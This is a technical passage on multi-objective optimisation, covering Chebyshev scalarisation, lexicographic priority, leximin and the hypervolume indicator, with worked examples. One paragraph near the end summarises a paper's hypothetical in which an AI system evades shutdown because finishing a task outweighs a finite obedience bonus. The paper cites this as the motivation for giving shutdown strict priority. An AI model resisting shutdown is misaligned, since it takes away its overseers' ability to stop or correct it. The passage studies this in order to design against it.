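At $p = 1$ this is a weighted sum, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest shortfall. With equal weights, A and B score 10 for every $p$, while C scores 12 at $p = 1$ and about 8.5 at $p = 2$. C beats both once $p$ exceeds about 1.36. If C were at (1, 1), deep in the dent, $p$ would have to exceed 6.5. This approach is called compromise programming, and *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996) evaluated it and an exponential weighting method on design problems. Miettinen warns that the problem becomes harder to solve and numerically less stable as $p$ increases.

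### Repairing ties and kinks

Chebyshev scalarisation counts only the largest shortfall, so it ignores improvements in other objectives. For example, a new option D at (4, 6) dominates C, but its shortfalls are 6 and 4, so under equal weights it ties with C at 6 and the solver may return either. Qiu and colleagues prove that a unique minimiser is always Pareto optimal, and that some set of weights produces exactly the Pareto optimal policies. In this example, moving $w$ slightly below 0.5 makes D the only winner, but in a large problem nobody knows in advance which weights exclude dominated policies.

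The augmented form breaks the tie by adding a small multiple of the total shortfall:

$$\min_x \Bigl[\max_i w_i\,(z_i^* - f_i(x)) + \rho \sum_i (z_i^* - f_i(x))\Bigr].$$

At $\rho = 0.01$, C scores 6.12 and D scores 6.10. Every minimiser is now Pareto optimal, but a fixed $\rho$ excludes points with extreme exchange rates. Suppose (3.9, 9) replaced D. C would be Pareto optimal, because it is 0.1 better on the first objective. With $\rho = 0.03$, though, C scores worse than (3.9, 9) for all weights that sum to 1. Losing C would matter to few people in this case, but the method no longer covers the whole front.

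The maximum is also awkward for gradient methods, which improve a solution in small steps. At each step, only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall affects the direction. Near the solution, several shortfalls are almost equal, so the largest may change after every step and the search zigzags. Lin and colleagues report that, for convex objectives, getting within $\epsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for a smooth function. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps instead of 100.

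Their smooth version replaces the maximum with

$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i^* - f_i(x))}{\mu}\right).$$

This is never below the largest weighted shortfall and never more than $\mu \log m$ above it, where $m$ is the number of objectives. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, with weights that shift continuously towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. The function also removes the tie problem if every $w_i$ is positive, because improving any objective lowers its value. With $\mu = 1$ and both $w_i$ equal to 1, A and B score 10.00, C scores 6.69 and D scores 6.13.

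Too much smoothing makes the scalarisation behave like a weighted sum. With only A, B and C available and both weights at 1, C wins when $\mu$ is below about 12.2, and A and B beat it above that. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is a threshold for $\mu$ below which every Pareto optimal solution is reachable. Any $\mu$ works on a convex front, but on other fronts the threshold depends on the front's shape, which is usually unknown.

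They tested the idea on six synthetic problems and five engineering designs, training a model that turns any choice of weights into a solution. They measured the hypervolume lost relative to the true front. Smooth Chebyshev was best on 10 of the 11 problems, and the weighted sum narrowly beat it on the other, a hatch cover. For a rocket injector with three objectives, the loss was 0.142 for the weighted sum, 0.027 for ordinary Chebyshev and 0.011 for the smooth version. However, no single value of $\mu$ was best for all five designs. In a separate test on the same injector, the loss was 0.020 at $\mu = 0.01$ and 0.032 at $\mu = 1$, which is worse than with no smoothing.

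Qiu and colleagues later adapted both versions of the method to reinforcement learning. The maximum in the ordinary version has a kink, so they rewrite it as a game in which an opponent distributes extra weight $v$ among the shortfalls, and the algorithm updates $v$ and the policy in turn. But for a fixed $v$, the policy's problem is a weighted sum again. With A, B and C, the opponent can do no better than an even split, which gives A and B a weighted shortfall of 5 each. The best single option is C, whose largest shortfall is 6. The difference between 5 and 6 is another duality gap, and it is why their algorithms work only for randomised policies. They leave efficient algorithms for deterministic policies as an open question.

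*Few for Many* (2024) looks for a small set of solutions to serve many objectives, and measures each objective's shortfall using whichever member of the set does best on it. If the set may have two members, A and B together have no shortfall, so C is unnecessary. The smooth version guarantees that every solution in an optimal set is weakly Pareto optimal.

### Aspirations and search lines

Instead of the ideal point, a decision maker can name the scores they hope for. Wierzbicki's achievement functions (1982) compare each solution with this aspiration point $r$ and maximise the smallest weighted surplus, plus a small term to break ties:

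$$\max_x \Bigl[\min_i w_i\,(f_i(x) - r_i) + \rho \sum_i f_i(x)\Bigr].$$

Much of the literature calls $r$ a reference point, a term also used for the unrelated poor vector from which hypervolume is measured. With the small term left out and both weights set to 1, aspirations of (3, 3) give C a surplus of 1 and A and B a surplus of $-3$. Aspirations of (6, 6), which no option reaches, give C $-2$ and A and B $-6$. C wins both times, so an aspiration, unlike a minimum level, can be too high without making the problem unsolvable. An aspiration can also be too low without harm. If there were an option at (3, 3), minimising the distance to aspirations of (3, 3) would return it, but the achievement function would still prefer C.

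The weights still affect which option wins, however. Someone who states two targets also decides, through the scaling, which shortfall is worse, even if they don't realise it. With aspirations of (8, 5) and equal weights, C wins with $-4$ against $-5$ for A. Doubling the weight on the first objective changes C's score to $-8$ and leaves A's at $-5$, so A wins.

Das and Dennis's normal-boundary intersection gets its even spacing from starting points placed at equal intervals on the line between the best solutions for each objective. It searches from each starting point at right angles to the line. In the example, the line runs from A to B. The search from (5, 5) along the direction (1, 1) finds C behind the starting point, at $t = -1$ in $(5 + t, 5 + t)$, so the method can reach solutions in a dent in the front.

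But the solution has to lie exactly on the search line. From (6, 4) the line meets none of the three options, so the search from there fails. The method can also return a dominated solution. If there were an option at (2, 3), it would be the only one on the line through (4.5, 5.5), and the method would return it even though C is better on both objectives. With three or more objectives, the lines can miss outer parts of the front.

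The scalarisation of Pascoletti and Serafini (1984) relaxes the exact requirement. From a starting point $a$ and a direction $r$, which is now a direction and no longer a target, it solves

$$\max_{x,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x) \ge a_i + t\,r_i \text{ for all } i.$$

The search from (6, 4) along (1, 1) now selects C, with $t = -2$. If all the $r_i$ are positive, this is an achievement function without the tie-breaking term, with aspirations $a$ and weights $1/r_i$. If $r$ points along a single objective, it is the epsilon-constraint method.

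De Weer and colleagues compared these methods on the design of a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end. The two objectives were to minimise the volume of material and to minimise compliance, the inverse of stiffness. Each method produced 20 designs. The weighted sum left irregular gaps between them. The epsilon-constraint method that minimised volume crowded its designs at low volumes, and the one that minimised compliance crowded them at high volumes. Pascoletti–Serafini, with search directions perpendicular to the line between the extreme designs, spaced its designs almost evenly. Their hypervolume was 0.4681, against 0.4652 and 0.4644 for the two epsilon-constraint variants and 0.4629 for the weighted sum.

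The gain over the weighted sum is only about 1%, so on this problem the choice of method affected spacing far more than the total area covered. All four methods also used a solver that finds local optima and can get stuck with a poor beam layout. In that case, even weak Pareto optimality is not guaranteed. The table assumes the solver finds the true optimum.

| Method | Coverage of the front | Guarantee for each solution | Information needed | Computational difficulty |
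|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Supported points only | Pareto optimal if all weights are positive | Weights | Same as for one objective |
| Epsilon-constraint, enforced directly | All points | Weakly Pareto optimal; Pareto optimal if unique or augmented | A main objective and a level for each of the others | Infeasible levels; large grids with many objectives |
| Epsilon-constraint with a multiplier | Supported points only | May break the constraint or overshoot it | Same as above | Easy steps, but the multiplier may never settle |
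| Chebyshev | All points | Weakly Pareto optimal; Pareto optimal if unique | Weights and the ideal point | Kinks; about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps on convex problems |
| Augmented Chebyshev | All but points with extreme exchange rates | Pareto optimal | Weights, the ideal point and $\rho$ | Kinks |
| Smooth Chebyshev | All points if $\mu$ is small enough | Pareto optimal if all weights are positive | Weights, the ideal point and $\mu$ | About $1/\epsilon$ steps on convex problems |
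| Achievement function | Same as augmented Chebyshev | Pareto optimal with the tie-breaking term | Aspirations, scaling weights and $\rho$ | Kinks |
| Normal-boundary intersection | Includes unsupported points; gaps possible with three or more objectives | None; may be dominated | The best solution for each objective | Exact constraints; some lines meet no solution |
| Pascoletti–Serafini | All points | Weakly Pareto optimal | Starting points and a direction | One extra variable and a constraint per objective |

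## What follows from putting objectives in strict order of priority?

The epsilon-constraint method sets a minimum level for one objective and then optimises another. If the level is the highest value that any solution reaches, the result is lexicographic ordering, in which no gain on a lower objective can make up for any loss on a higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. In symbols, $y$ beats $y'$ if there is some $k$ with

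$$y_i = y'_i \text{ for all } i < k, \quad \text{and} \quad y_k > y'_k.$$

The usual procedure solves one problem per objective:

1. Maximise $f_1$ alone and call the best value $v_1$.
2. Maximise $f_2$ among the solutions with $f_1(x) = v_1$, and call the best value $v_2$.
3. Maximise $f_3$ among the solutions with $f_1(x) = v_1$ and $f_2(x) = v_2$, and continue down the list.

The procedure can stop as soon as only one solution is left. For A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4), if the first objective has priority, step 1 leaves only A, so there is no need to compare the second scores. Reversing the order of priority gives B.

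A lexicographically optimal solution $x^*$ is always Pareto optimal. If another solution dominated $x^*$, it would be better on the first objective where the two differed. It would then rank above $x^*$ in the lexicographic order, which contradicts the optimality of $x^*$.

The winner is also an extreme point, meaning that it never lies strictly between two other attainable points. Suppose its objective vector $y^*$ were an average $ty + (1-t)y'$ of two attainable vectors, with $t$ strictly between 0 and 1. Neither $y$ nor $y'$ can exceed $y^*$ on the first objective, so both must equal it there. The same argument applies to each later objective in turn, so $y = y' = y^*$. A coin toss between A and B therefore never wins. C never wins either, because it is best on neither objective. With $m$ objectives there are $m!$ possible orders, so the method can reach at most $m!$ points on the front,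 or two points when there are two objectives, however long the front is.

### The price of a strict order

If we add an option E at (9.9, 9), most people would readily choose it, but strict order still selects A, giving up 9 units of the second objective to gain 0.1 of the first. It would select A even if E's second score were a million. A weighted sum selects E for every weight on the first objective between about 0.09 and 0.99.

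If someone rounds the first scores to whole numbers, A and E tie at 10 and E wins. So the precision of the measurements matters a great deal, even though strict order has no weights to set. A small error can also break a tie. Suppose two options score (10, 0) and (10, 9), so that strict order picks the second. If an error lowers the second option's first score by 0.001, the first option wins instead. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, credit Klepikova (1985) with showing that lexicographic optimisation is unstable, in that arbitrarily small changes in a problem's coefficients can dramatically change the optimal solutions and their scores.

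### Why no single number represents the order

With finitely many options, each option's rank under the strict order can serve as its score. A single score also works if the first objective takes only whole-number values, since the second objective can be rescaled to lie strictly between 0 and 1 and then added to the first.

When the first objective can take any real value, no such score exists. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954, and *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) generalises the argument. Suppose some function $u$ gave every pair of scores a real number that respected the order. For each real number $r$, the pair $(r, 1)$ beats $(r, 0)$, so there is a gap between $u(r, 0)$ and $u(r, 1)$. If $q$ is larger than $r$, then $(q, 0)$ beats $(r, 1)$, so the gap for $q$ lies entirely above the gap for $r$. The gaps therefore never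 overlap, and each contains a different fraction. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many real numbers, so $u$ cannot exist.

The proof uses only two values of the second objective, so even a yes-or-no tie-breaker rules out a single score. Banerjee also applies the argument to a rule that ranks pairs by their total and breaks ties in favour of the more even pair. A single score can represent the lexicographic order if the scale includes infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. One such score is $y_1 + \epsilon y_2$, where $\epsilon$ is an infinitesimal, and Rizza studies utility functions of this kind.

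Economists have a different replacement, from expected utility theory. The options are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed that a person can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and that the comparisons don't run in circles (transitivity). They also assumed that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion never changes which is better (independence). Their fourth axiom, continuity, is that if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. People who satisfy all four axioms act as if they maximised the average of a single number, their utility.

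Strict priority violates only the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. For a courier, a fast delivery is better than a slow one, and a slow one is better than a fatal accident. Continuity requires some probability of an accident at which a fast delivery is exactly as good as a safe slow one. If safety has strict priority, no such probability exists, because the fast delivery is better when there is no chance of an accident and worse when there is any chance at all.

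Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, the other three axioms still give expected utilities, but as vectors compared lexicographically. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gave a more direct derivation. The vector is not unique, because adding a multiple of a higher-priority utility to a lower one changes no comparison. The lower one counts only when the higher ones are equal. Nakamura, in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (2000), points out that Hausner's vectors are certain to have finite length only if the space of lotteries has finite dimension, as it does when there are finitely many outcomes. Nakamura's example is an investor who prefers the gamble with the higher average return and uses the variance only to break ties. This investor would refuse a certain €100 in favour of a coin toss for €0 or €200.02, because the average is one cent higher.

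### Priorities in a sequence of decisions

Hausner's theorem concerns one choice among lotteries. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend it to an agent that acts repeatedly and passes through a sequence of events. They add an axiom of memorylessness, under which past events don't affect the ranking of possible futures. (An exception covers events that end the sequence.) If $e$ is the next event and $\tau$ is everything after it, the utility vector must then satisfy

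$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau),$$

where $r(e)$ is a vector of rewards. $\Gamma(e)$ plays the part of a discount factor but is a matrix, with positive entries on its diagonal and zeros above it. The zeros prevent low-priority utility from leaking into a higher-priority component, while influence in the other direction is allowed.

This leaves open how many components the vector has. Shakerinava and colleagues settle it with an axiom they call "Safety First". They assume an outcome $o^\dagger$ so bad that, for any two safe lotteries $p$ and $q$ and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

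$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\text{ is worse than }\; q.$$

If preferences among the safe lotteries satisfy continuity, two components are enough. The agent first compares the probability of avoiding $o^\dagger$, and compares the expected utility of the safe outcomes only if those probabilities are equal. Over a sequence, a reward collected now is multiplied by the probability that everything afterwards stays safe. If that probability is 90%, a reward of 10 adds 9 to the second component.

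A more common way to put safety into a sequential problem is to maximise reward subject to a limit on expected harm. Suppose a courier company allows an average of one accident per 10,000 trips. From its north depot, a quick road carries a risk of 2 in 10,000 and a slow road carries none. Trips from the south depot have no risk. If half the trips start in the north, drivers there can always take the quick road. If all trips start there, they can take it only half the time, for instance by coin toss. So the best rule for a driver at the north depot depends on the share of trips that start in the south, and it may need randomisation. Ranking options this way also violates independence. On its own, the quick road breaks the limit, so the slow road is better, but when each is mixed equally with southern trips, the quick road meets the limit and is better.

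Neither problem arises under strict priority, where every driver from the north takes the slow road. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic problem always has a policy that doesn't randomise, depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state, provided the diagonal entries of $\Gamma$ are below 1. Ordinary single-reward problems also have such a policy. These properties seem to come from independence, since strict priority satisfies it and a limit on expected harm does not.

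When the harm limit is zero, constrained and lexicographic optimisation give the same answer if a harmless policy exists. If every available policy carries some risk of harm, the constrained problem has no solution, while the lexicographic one returns the least risky policy.

### When very large weights are enough

Debreu's result rules out a score that ranks every possible pair correctly, but a weighted sum can often find the winner in one particular problem. With weight $N$ on the first objective and 1 on the second, A has the highest weighted sum among A, B, C and E once $10N$ exceeds $9.9N + 9$, which means $N$ above 90.

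For two objectives on any finite set, it is enough for $N$ to exceed the range of the second objective divided by the smallest non-zero gap in the first. With $k$ objectives, people typically use the weights $N^{k-1}, N^{k-2}, \dots, 1$. But if E's first score were 9.999, the required $N$ would be 9,000. On a continuum, the gaps can be arbitrarily small. In the quarter disc from the discussion of weighted sums, strict order picks (1, 0), a corner that no positive weights select. With $N = 100$, the weighted sum picks about (0.99995, 0.01).

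Linear programs are an exception, even though their solutions form a continuum. In these problems the objectives are linear and the constraints are linear inequalities. Sherali and Soyster proved in 1983 that some finite weights always reproduce the lexicographic solutions exactly. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives an explicit bound for problems with whole-number coefficients:

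$$N \ge 3\,\Delta(A)\,\max_i \|c_i\|_1.$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of constraint coefficients, $\Delta(A)$ is the largest absolute value of the determinant of any square submatrix of $A$, and $\|c_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in objective $i$. The proof uses the fact that the feasible region has flat sides, which means that any solution that isn't optimal can be improved by moving in one of finitely many whole-number directions. Each of these directions changes an objective by a whole number, so a non-zero change can't be arbitrarily small. If the variables must be whole numbers, the bound is multiplied by the number of variables.

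For the farmer with ten hectares of wheat and barley, the bound is 3, although any $N$ above 1 would work. In larger problems, the determinants can become very large. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so with $N = 1{,}000$ and seven objectives, the lowest-priority objective can be lost to rounding. Small weights sometimes work, though without a guarantee. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) used powers of 2, which gave the lexicographic solution on all the test instances that the solver finished in time, but they would fail on A and E.

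Randomising among finitely many options also produces a region with flat sides, so a large enough weight still gives the right policy there. How large the weight must be depends on the problem. For example, an agent that loses a million points for a disaster will accept a one-in-two-million chance of disaster to gain one point. An agent that gave strict priority to avoiding disaster would refuse, as long as a safer option existed.

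### Slack, thresholds and targets

The most direct way to soften a strict order is to allow some slack $s$ in the first objective. After finding the best first score $v_1$, the procedure keeps every solution with $f_1(x) \ge v_1 - s$ and maximises the second objective among them. A slack of 0.1 is enough for the procedure to select E.

The second step ignores any loss in the more important objective that falls within the slack. With a slack of 0.1, it selects (9.9, 9.01) over (10, 9), giving up 0.1 of the more important objective to gain 0.01 of the less important one. The result also depends on options that nobody wants. Adding (10.05, 0) raises the cut-off from 9.9 to 9.95, which rules out (9.9, 9.01).

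Treating small differences as ties in pairwise comparisons can produce cycles, although it seems to avoid this cut-off. For example, if differences of up to 0.1 on the first objective count as ties, (9.92, 1) beats (10, 0) on the second objective, and (9.84, 2) beats (9.92, 1) in the same way. But (10, 0) beats (9.84, 2) on the first objective, because they differ by 0.16.

A threshold fixes the cut-off in advance instead of measuring it from the best available score. The first objective counts only up to a level $t$, so the rule compares $\min(f_1(x), t)$ before $f_2$. With $t = 9$, A and E tie on the first objective and E beats A on the second, whatever other options are available. Setting $t$ takes the same knowledge as setting a minimum level in the epsilon-constraint method. If $t$ is 12, no option reaches it and the rule picks A, as strict ordering does. If $t$ is too low, the first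 objective hardly matters. Both slack and thresholds can return a dominated solution, since they ignore some differences on the first objective. With $t = 9$, for example, (9.5, 9) and (9.9, 9) tie. Breaking such ties on the original scores prevents this.

Preemptive goal programming minimises deviations from targets in order of priority. Ogryczak and Lahoda show that it can fail even when the planner's targets are out of reach. Their example has two costs, with the best trade-offs on a line from (1, 2) to (2, 1), and the planner sets targets of 0 and 3. No solution has a first cost below 1, so (1, 2) and (1, 3) both come as close as possible to the first target. Since (1, 3) hits the second target exactly, the method may return it, although (1, 2) has the same first cost and a lower second cost.

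Their repair gives credit for beating a target. It first minimises the worst weighted deviation, where a deviation is negative if the result beats its target, and then minimises the sum of the deviations as a lower priority. This is an achievement function that uses strict priority instead of the small constant $\rho$, which removes the risk of setting $\rho$ too high. The result is always Pareto optimal.

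Another weakness of long priority lists is that once the higher levels leave only one solution, the lower levels cannot change the result. Amador and Romero (1989) examined 20 goal programs from the literature and found that almost 26% of the priority levels had no effect. Planners who put an objective in fifth place may believe that they have taken it into account when they have not.

### Priority for the worst-off objective

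Leximin sorts each option's scores from lowest to highest and compares the sorted lists lexicographically, so priority goes to whichever objective has the lowest score instead of following a fixed ranking. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) gives the example of (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1). The third option ranks last because its lowest score is 1. The other two tie at 2, and the first wins because its next-lowest score is 4 rather than 3.

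Leximin selects C from A, B and C because C's lowest score is 4, while the lowest score of each of the others is 0. So a strict order can reach an unsupported point if it ranks positions in the sorted list of scores instead of the objectives. Like Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights and a common ideal value, leximin maximises the lowest score, but it also breaks ties, so its result is always Pareto optimal. Network engineers were early users of leximin, to divide bandwidth fairly. Diana and colleagues (2021) applied it to the accuracy of a prediction model across demographic groups.

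Leximin requires scores to be comparable across objectives, which ordinary lexicographic ordering doesn't. It ranks (4, 4) above (3, 9), but doubling the first objective's scale changes the options to (8, 4) and (6, 9) and reverses the ranking. Leximin can also be as extreme as any other strict order. For example, it would rank an option at (0.1, 0.1) above both A and B.

Leximin can be fragile in computation as well. The standard algorithm maximises the lowest score, then the second lowest without reducing the lowest, and so on. Abernethy and colleagues show that on some sets, any error tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero can ruin the result, however small it is. One of their examples is the convex set of points with $x_1$ between $-1$ and 0, $x_2$ and $x_3$ between 0 and 1, and

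$$x_1(x_3 - 1) \ge x_2^2.$$

The leximin solution is (0, 0, 1), but an algorithm with tolerance $\varepsilon$ may return $(-\varepsilon^2, \varepsilon/2, 3/4)$. Reducing the lowest score by only $\varepsilon^2$ allows a larger gain of $\varepsilon/2$ in the next, and that gain reduces the highest score by 1/4. The highest score stays at 3/4 however small $\varepsilon$ is. This can't happen if the set is a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Hartman and colleagues (2023) proved that a small enough error always gives a result close to leximin, but they define closeness differently.

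A popular shortcut minimises $\sum_i e^{-c x_i}$ for a large $c$. If all objectives have the same weight and ideal value, this is the same as smooth Chebyshev scalarisation with $\mu = 1/c$. Abernethy and colleagues prove that, as $c$ grows, the shortcut converges to leximin on every set where small tolerances are harmless. The two lowest scores are never more than about $(\log n)/c$ below their leximin values, where $n$ is the number of objectives, but the others can be far below theirs. On the line segment from (0.001, 0.001, 1) to (0, 2/3, 2/3), leximin picks the first endpoint. With $c = 10$, the shortcut picks a point whose third score is about 0.69 rather than 1.

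### Is strict priority a reasonable statement of values?

Some people use a strict order because they believe that no gain in a lower-priority good can compensate for a loss in a higher-priority one. A finite weight misrepresents this view, since a large enough gain in the lower-priority good would always outweigh the loss. By Hausner's theorem, their preferences can still be complete and transitive and satisfy independence, so they are not incoherent. They also don't have to specify an exchange rate between the goods.

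*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues for strict priority in the case of an AI system that should shut down when told to. Suppose the system's utility is the value of its task plus 1,000 points for obeying. If evading the shutdown lets it finish a task worth 1,001, it maximises utility by evading. A bigger bonus only raises the task value at which this happens. The paper therefore gives the shutdown instruction strict priority over all tasks, and notes that many ethical theories contain priorities of this kind. The preference must also depend on what the human has said, because a system that always valued being shut down would try to bring it about.

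The main objection is that the lower objective would hardly ever count, because exact ties on the higher one are rare when outcomes are uncertain. Under "Safety First", for example, almost every action slightly changes the probability of a disaster. A manufacturer that put accident prevention strictly first would have to close its factories, because idle factories are safer. Most people accept a small risk of death for a modest benefit when they drive to a restaurant. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves write that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where objectives can't be traded off, and that these cases may be less common in practice.

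The objection is weaker when the top priority is a rule about actions. Many actions comply fully with "do not disable the off switch", so they tie, and usefulness can decide between them. Strict priority therefore looks more plausible for Benavoli and colleagues' shutdown instruction than for the probability of an accident. But someone still has to define what counts as disabling the switch. If a software update has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the switch, forbidding the update brings back the original problem, and allowing it means accepting some risk to the top priority for the sake of a lower one. The boundary is even harder to draw with a learned measure of compliance, because its scores rarely tie exactly.

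## What does hypervolume measure, and what does it reward when it becomes the target?

A weighted sum or a strict order of priority selects one solution at a time. People who want to see several trade-offs before choosing also need a way to compare whole sets of solutions, and the most common measure for this is hypervolume. The measurement starts from a poor objective vector $r$, the reference point. Each solution $y$ that is at least as good as $r$ on every objective dominates a box with one corner at $r$ and the opposite corner at $y$. The hypervolume of a set $S$ is the volume of all these boxes together, counting overlaps once:

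$$\mathrm{HV}_r(S) = \operatorname{vol}\Bigl(\,\bigcup_{y \in S,\; y \ge r} [r, y]\Bigr).$$

With two objectives, the boxes are rectangles and the volume is an area. A solution's *contribution* is the volume that it alone dominates, which is how much the hypervolume would fall without it. Zitzler and Thiele proposed hypervolume in the late 1990s for comparing optimisation algorithms. It was first called the "size of the space covered", according to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020).

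### How the reference point changes the ranking

Suppose one algorithm returns A (10, 0) and B (0, 10), and another returns only C (4, 4). Which set has the larger hypervolume depends on the reference point from which it is measured.

| Reference point | {A, B} | {C} | {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| (−1, −1) | 21 | 25 | 37 |
| (−5, −5) | 125 | 81 | 141 |

From (0, 0), A's rectangle has no height and B's has no width, so neither has any area. From (−1, −1), each rectangle has an area of 11 and they overlap in a unit square, so together they cover 21. From (−5, −5), each has an area of 75 and they overlap in 25, so together they cover 125. From $(-d, -d)$, the set {A, B} scores $20d + d^2$ and {C} scores $16 + 8d + d^2$, so {C} scores higher when $d < 4/3$ and {A, B} scores higher when $d > 4/3$.

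When all three options are in the set, C contributes 16 to the hypervolume for each of these reference points, although no weighted sum selects it. A and B contribute $6d$ each. A search that has to drop one of the three therefore loses the least hypervolume by dropping A or B when $d$ is below 8/3, and C when $d$ is above that.

If the set may hold only one solution, hypervolume is the product of that solution's leads over the reference point. Nash's theory of bargaining uses the same product, with the outcome of failed negotiations as the reference point. Here it equals

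$$(y_1 + d)(y_2 + d) = d^2 + d\,(y_1 + y_2) + y_1 y_2.$$

The term $d^2$ is the same for every option, so it does not affect the ranking. As $d$ grows, the middle term outweighs the last one, so with a distant reference point, hypervolume ranks single solutions almost as an equally weighted sum would. C has a larger hypervolume than A and B when $d$ is below 8, and a smaller one than both when $d$ is above 8.

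Units matter less for hypervolume than for weighted sums. Doubling the scale of one objective, and rescaling the reference point to match, doubles every hypervolume and leaves the ranking of sets unchanged.

### Why a dominating set scores higher

Hypervolume is consistent with dominance for any reference point. Suppose that for every solution in a set $S'$, the set $S$ contains one that is at least as good on every objective. Then every box of $S'$ lies inside a box of $S$, so $S$ has at least as much hypervolume as $S'$.

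The score is strictly higher if $S$ also contains a solution $s$ that beats $r$ on every objective and that nothing in $S'$ equals or dominates. Each member of $S'$ then falls short of $s$ on at least one objective. Let $\varepsilon > 0$ be smaller than all these shortfalls and smaller than the lead of $s$ over $r$ on every objective. The cube that extends down from $s$ by $\varepsilon$ on each objective lies inside the region that $S$ dominates and outside the region that $S'$ dominates, so the score of $S$ is higher by at least $\varepsilon^m$.

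The condition about beating $r$ is necessary because, with $r$ = (0, 0), the sets {A} and {(9, 0)} both have hypervolume 0, although A dominates (9, 0). The converse of the result is false, since {C} has a higher hypervolume than {A, B} for the same $r$, but neither set dominates the other. Adding a solution never lowers the hypervolume, so comparisons between sets of different sizes also favour the larger set.

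Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, describe hypervolume as the only common measure that always ranks a dominating set above the set it dominates. An algorithm that measured only how evenly its solutions were spread could improve its score by moving them away from the front, which an algorithm that maximised hypervolume could not do.

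### Where a fixed number of solutions settles

Dominance says little about which points on the front a search should keep when it can keep only $\mu$ of them. Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009), in *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator*, studied this question for two objectives. Write the front as a decreasing curve $y = f(x)$ and number the solutions from left to right. Cutting the dominated region into vertical strips gives

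$$\mathrm{HV} = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} (x_i - x_{i-1})\,(f(x_i) - r_2), \quad \text{with } x_0 = r_1.$$

Moving solution $i$ slightly to the right widens its strip but also lowers it. At the best position the gain and the loss balance:

$$f(x_i) - f(x_{i+1}) = |f'(x_i)|\,(x_i - x_{i-1}).$$

So each solution's position depends on its two neighbours and on the slope of the front. The reference point appears in the condition only for the first and last solutions.

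On a straight front the slope is constant, so the condition makes all the gaps equal. For the farmer with ten hectares of wheat and barley, the best five plans are evenly spaced, but they include the two single-crop plans only if the reference point is far enough away. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the threshold for a line of length 1 along each axis as $r \le -1/(\mu - 1)$ on both objectives. For the farmer, this means (−2.5, −2.5) or lower. With the reference point at (0, 0), the best five plans would all mix the crops.

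On a curved front, a gap of width $h$ between neighbours leaves a sliver of about $\tfrac{1}{2}|f'|h^2$ undominated. Making the total area of these slivers as small as possible puts a density of solutions proportional to $\sqrt{|f'(x)|}$ along the horizontal axis. Along the curve itself, the density is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{|f'| + 1/|f'|}},$$

which is highest where the slope is −1. Solutions therefore crowd into the parts of the front where the objectives trade at about one for one, and thin out where the front is nearly flat or nearly vertical. On a quarter circle, the density five degrees from either end is about 42% of the density in the middle. Whether the front bulges or dents makes no difference to the formula, so hypervolume has no blind spot inside a dent.

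Some endpoints, such as the top of a quarter-circle front, are never in the finite set with the largest hypervolume, however distant the finite reference point. The front is flat there, so a small step away from the end widens the dominated region and barely worsens the second objective. For fronts without this problem, *Hypervolume-based multiobjective optimization* (2012) shows that a reference point slightly worse than the nadir point is enough to include the ends as the number of solutions grows without limit.

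With three objectives, even spacing can fail to maximise hypervolume even when the solutions lie on a straight line. Shang and colleagues give an example in which the first two objectives always agree and the third conflicts with both. Three evenly spaced solutions are (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0), and the reference point is −0.5 on every objective. Moving the middle solution to (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) raises its hypervolume contribution from 0.375 to 0.384, because two objectives that always agree count twice in the volume. The same effect appears with a single solution $(x, x, 1-x)$ and a reference point at zero. Its hypervolume is $x^2(1-x)$, which is highest at $x = 2/3$. Without the duplicate objective, it would be highest at $x = 1/2$. Adding a second measure of nearly the same quality therefore shifts the result towards that quality, even if no weights were set.

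Sets with high hypervolume approximate the rest of the front well. A set has an approximation ratio of $\delta$ if, for every point on the front, some member of the set comes within a factor $\delta$ of it on all objectives. Bringmann and Friedrich proved that, in the worst case over fronts, a set of $\mu$ solutions with maximal hypervolume has asymptotically the same ratio as the best possible set of that size. For straight fronts and fronts of the form $c/x$, Friedrich and colleagues showed that the set with maximal hypervolume is also the set with the best ratio, provided both sets must include the ends of the front.

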